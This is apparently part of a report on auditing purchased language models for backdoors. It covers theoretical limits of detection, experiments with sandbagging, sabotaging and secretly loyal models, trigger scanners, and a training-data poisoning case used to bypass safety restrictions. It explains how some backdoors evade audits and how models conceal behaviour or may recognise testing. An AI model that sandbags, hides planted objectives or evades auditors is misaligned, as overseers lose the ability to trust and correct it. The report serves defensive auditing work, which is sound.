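### Certifying every model and catching some

Undetectability limits every efficient test. If no efficient auditor can distinguish backdoored models from clean reference models with an advantage above ε, then an efficient test that passes a fraction p of the clean models must pass at least a fraction p − ε of the backdoored ones. For example, if ε is 0.01, a test that passes 95 percent of clean models passes at least 94 percent of backdoored ones, and a test that never passes a backdoored model passes at most 1 percent of clean ones.

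So no efficient test can certify every clean model while rejecting every backdoored one. This conclusion requires that the hardness assumption holds, that the auditor has no more access than the theorem allows, and that the auditor must accept clean models of the kind in the reference distribution.

These conditions already hold for language models that an auditor can only query. The signature backdoor works with any model, and the clean models in its theorem are ordinary ones. The last condition fails for auditors who have the weights, because the bank can refuse a language model that arrives obfuscated or with unexplained noise. Neither theorem applies if the auditor insists on ordinary trained weights. Those weights may still be unsafe to certify, since they may contain an undetectable backdoor even if no one has proved that one can exist.

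Even where all the conditions hold, the theorems do not show that audits are useless. Choudhary and colleagues describe their proof as a counterexample argument, in which every efficient detector fails on a pair of distributions. Such an argument shows only that no efficient detector works in all cases. Similarly, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely find infinite loops. The cryptographic results apply only to models that the construction produces, but they are stronger than the result about programs because detection fails on nearly all of those models, not just on a few contrived ones.

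Suppose a repository receives 1,000 language models, of which 45 have crude backdoors and 5 have undetectable ones. A test that catches 80 percent of the crude backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would remove 36 backdoored models and about 10 clean ones. The share of backdoored models would fall from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent. Catching every crude backdoor would still leave it at about 0.5 percent. The test is therefore useful for reducing risk, but of little use to someone who needs certainty.

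These figures assume that attackers do not change their methods in response to the test. If all 50 used an undetectable construction, the test would be worthless. For now, switching to one is difficult. Kalavasis and colleagues' construction needs an obfuscator that nobody can run at this scale, and the other constructions have no proof for a transformer trained end to end. An attacker who poisons the training data instead loses the guarantee of undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral defences look for the traces it leaves. Passing an audit is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the audit can detect, and its value depends on how many attackers are limited to those kinds.

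### What each level of access reveals

The table shows what an efficient auditor can learn about each backdoor, whether or not anyone has made it work in a language model. "Original checkpoint" means a copy of the model saved before the trainer edited, fine-tuned or obfuscated it. For backdoors in the random numbers, it means the initial weights. The training record includes the data, code, random numbers and intermediate weights. The last column assumes the auditor can verify all of it except the source of the random numbers.

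| Backdoor | Queries | Weights and code | Weights plus original checkpoint | Full training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | Nothing | The verifier, but no working trigger | Exactly what the trainer added | The step that added it |
| Cryptographic circuits in a transformer | No working trigger | Possibly the circuits, but no working trigger | Which weights the trainer changed | The edit itself |
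| Mislabelled fine-tuning data | No proven limit | No proven limit | How fine-tuning changed the weights, which may point to the trigger | The mislabelled examples |
| Pancake vectors | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the pattern was there from the start | Nothing, without proof of where the random numbers came from |
| Planted vector in a frozen first layer | At most a small advantage | At most a small advantage | No more than the weights alone | No more, without proof of where the random numbers came from |
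| Sparse direction under added noise | Nothing, if noised models are the reference | Nothing, if noised models are the reference | The added noise, but not whether it hides a direction | The step that changed the weights |
| Dormant branch in an obfuscated model | Nothing | Only that the model is obfuscated | Nothing more | The branch, if the auditor repeats the obfuscation |

The row for sparse directions applies only within the range that the theorem covers, and the tested image classifiers were far outside it.

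An original checkpoint helps most against a trainer who altered a finished model. It does not help against the dormant branch unless the auditor also has the random numbers that the obfuscator used. A bank negotiating access to an obfuscated language model should therefore ask for these numbers along with the weights, or refuse the model.

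## What audits of language models find in practice

Researchers have used ordinary training to plant hidden behaviours in many language models and measured how often auditors find them. The training is usually fine-tuning on examples or descriptions of the behaviour. None of these tests used a cryptographic backdoor, so the results are not evidence for or against the theorems. They show how the bank's auditor might fare against a Snoogle that fine-tunes its language model but uses no cryptography. Some of the planted behaviours need no secret trigger, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor.

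### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did. In Anthropic's 2025 game, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three teams found it. The fourth was the only one without access to the weights and the training data. One team's failure is weak evidence that this access matters, and it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

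Anthropic later gave the same task to an automated investigator, a language model with auditing tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator solved the task in 13 percent of runs, or 42 percent when Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs.

Auditors do well when a model does not conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because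 averaging over so many conversations obscured the incriminating ones.

The outcome was very different in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where the models concealed their behaviour. Sandbagging means scoring below one's true ability on a test. The first team trained two models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, which works much like a backdoor trigger. It also trained three harmless decoys with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

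The auditors first spent 160 person-hours on the five models, using queries and the models' internal activations. They classified one model correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three decoys. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

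Training was still the most useful tool. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the behaviour than at detecting it.

### What access to the weights adds

Sheshadri and colleagues compared forms of access on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to disclose it. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the auditor's ten final guesses described the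 planted behaviour.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best query-only tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It drops the chat format and uses a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

Tools that read or change the model's activations helped less, and had almost no net effect across the whole collection. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models to audit and stayed at about 34 percent on a second group. It fell by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the other two groups, whose training had explicitly penalised disclosure.

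Access to the weights may still help an auditor, because the experiment tested only one automated auditor with five tools, which it often used badly. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. On a model that cheated by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions. On a model biased against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two query-only tools reached 15.

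The best query-only tools also require the auditor to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, which not every commercial service allows. Anyone who holds the weights can do both. The experiment does not measure false alarms, because every model in the collection had a planted behaviour.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) suggests why reading activations may reveal little. The researchers trained models to keep a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender secret. For two of these three kinds of secret, a small auditing model identified the secret more than 90 percent of the time when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer or had the model write the user's next message. Activations helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse without using the secret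 internally. A dormant backdoor poses the same problem, since the auditor sees only the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

Querying a network and reading its weights can also reveal different triggers. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model audited small medical networks, three of which had a hidden trigger. Reading the weights exposed the trigger in one network, and queries exposed it in another. Neither method found the trigger in the third, although each network had only 433 parameters.

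### Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions

Talking to a model is a poor way to find behaviour that depends on a narrow condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the language model Qwen, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views favouring that politician. The models gave the harmful response in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1 in 40 of the similar conversations that did not.

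The researchers then tried five query-only methods, with 30 responses for each method and model. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it. Knowing the condition that activated the behaviour did not help either. When they knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent, depending on the method and model. No method produced a confirmed detection on the untrained versions of the models.

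An auditor could test every plausible politician with every plausible condition, but testing 100 politicians with 100 conditions, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. If the trigger could be an arbitrary string, the search would be far larger.

### Scanners that look for the trigger

Microsoft researchers shortened this search by getting the model to reveal candidate triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that works in four steps:

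1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with memorised examples from the data used to plant the backdoor.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. Triggers tend to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change what it writes.
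4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with a fixed sentence, and five of the six that responded by writing insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit), so a repository that scans thousands of models could wrongly flag hundreds.

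When the scanner missed a model, the trigger was either absent from the list of recurring strings or not ranked among the ten best candidates. The last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, so an auditor looking for biased loan decisions would have to design a different measure. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model files, may miss triggers planted to identify stolen models, and should be only one of several defences.

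Extracting memorised examples from a backdoored model does not always work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

One method compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor fine-tunes the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and reads the ones where their activations differ most.

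For eight backdoored models, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. They scored the top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. An attacker who trained the model to keep its activations close to the public model's could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

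These scores may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers specified a few of the related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The method also has no false alarm rate, because it only ranks candidates and doesn't decide whether any of them is a backdoor. The trigger scores much higher than anything similar to it. In one model, whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that came close to the trigger scored 3.7 above.

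Detection is much easier once the auditor has inputs that contain the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, on "sleeper agent" models whose backdoors had survived safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. It warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Such methods could monitor a model in use, but they do not identify which inputs an auditor should try.

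Working backwards from the bad behaviour to the trigger remains difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of by a fixed string. Their tools, which use the model's internals, recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant in a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street describes a similar search on three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. The firm released the complete weights. The participant first tried random prompts, which did not work.

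### Traces that a cryptographic backdoor need not leave

Most of these methods rely on side effects of training a model on examples that contain its trigger. A trainer who plants pancake vectors or attaches a signature verifier doesn't need such examples. The model would then have none to memorise, so the first step of Microsoft's scanner would find nothing useful.

The unusual attention and activations appear only when the input contains the trigger or something close to it. Ordinary backdoors respond to many inexact triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token of a five-token trigger was enough about half the time. A signature backdoor does not respond to inexact triggers, so an auditor without the key has no partial trigger to improve on.

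Comparing activations might still reveal a signature verifier built into the network. The verifier's intermediate values would look random on every input, so a fine-tuned copy probably could not reproduce them. Detecting the verifier would not give the auditor a working trigger, however.

Comparing checkpoints would not expose pancake vectors, because they are there from the start. Scanning the training data would not expose them either because, as Collins and colleagues point out, the white-box theorem holds even when the auditor can see that data.

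No such backdoor is known to work in a language model trained in the ordinary way, so for now scanners look for attacks that people can carry out. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes one from 2025 that needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the language model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass the model's safety restrictions.

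### Records to request

If the bank buys a language model from Snoogle, its auditor should ask for more than the weights:

- The checkpoint from which fine-tuning started, and the intermediate ones. Subtracting one from the next shows which weights changed and when. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the first checkpoint.
- All the training data, in the order in which Snoogle used it, including the records of human preferences.
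- The random seeds, with evidence that Snoogle did not choose them.
- The code for training the model and for running it, because the backdoor may be outside the weights.
- Permission to fine-tune a copy. In the sandbagging game, this exposed a model that the auditors had missed.

To measure what can be learned from the data, Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture and asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were poisoned.

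| Share of data poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Poisoned among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Every query-only method failed on the models trained on these mixtures unless the auditor knew the politician's name, so reading 100 training examples was more informative than questioning the finished model. But the numbers are small, and the rating missed many poisoned examples. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned examples, and five got the highest rating.

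A real attacker could also use far less poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the training data contained 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including a poisoned one, so the auditor would have to screen the whole collection. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training examples that pass any such screening.

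Another weakness of all these records is that Snoogle supplies them. It could train on poisoned data and hand over a clean dataset, so the auditor needs to link the records to the delivered weights, using the spot checks or proofs of training described earlier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar safeguards inside AI companies, including tamper-proof logs, records of where training data came from, and checks of the model's internals at each checkpoint.

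### Rules on access

Auditors of commercial language models seldom get this much. Cywiński and colleagues note that in 2025 outside auditors generally had only query access.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A customer such as the bank cannot use this power to inspect Snoogle's model.

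The research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of model weights, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for preventing secret changes to a model. They recommend that the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance.

Anthropic has gone further than query access in some respects. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The report describes the assessment as practice for obligations that the company's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

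For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor can use documents and interviews to judge how carefully a developer tests its models, but not to check the weights for a planted mechanism.

These reviews can still expose weaknesses in the developer's own audit. In another review, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. A bank that wanted checkpoints, training data and seeds from Snoogle would have to negotiate for them in its contract, preferably before training began, because Snoogle might not otherwise keep them.
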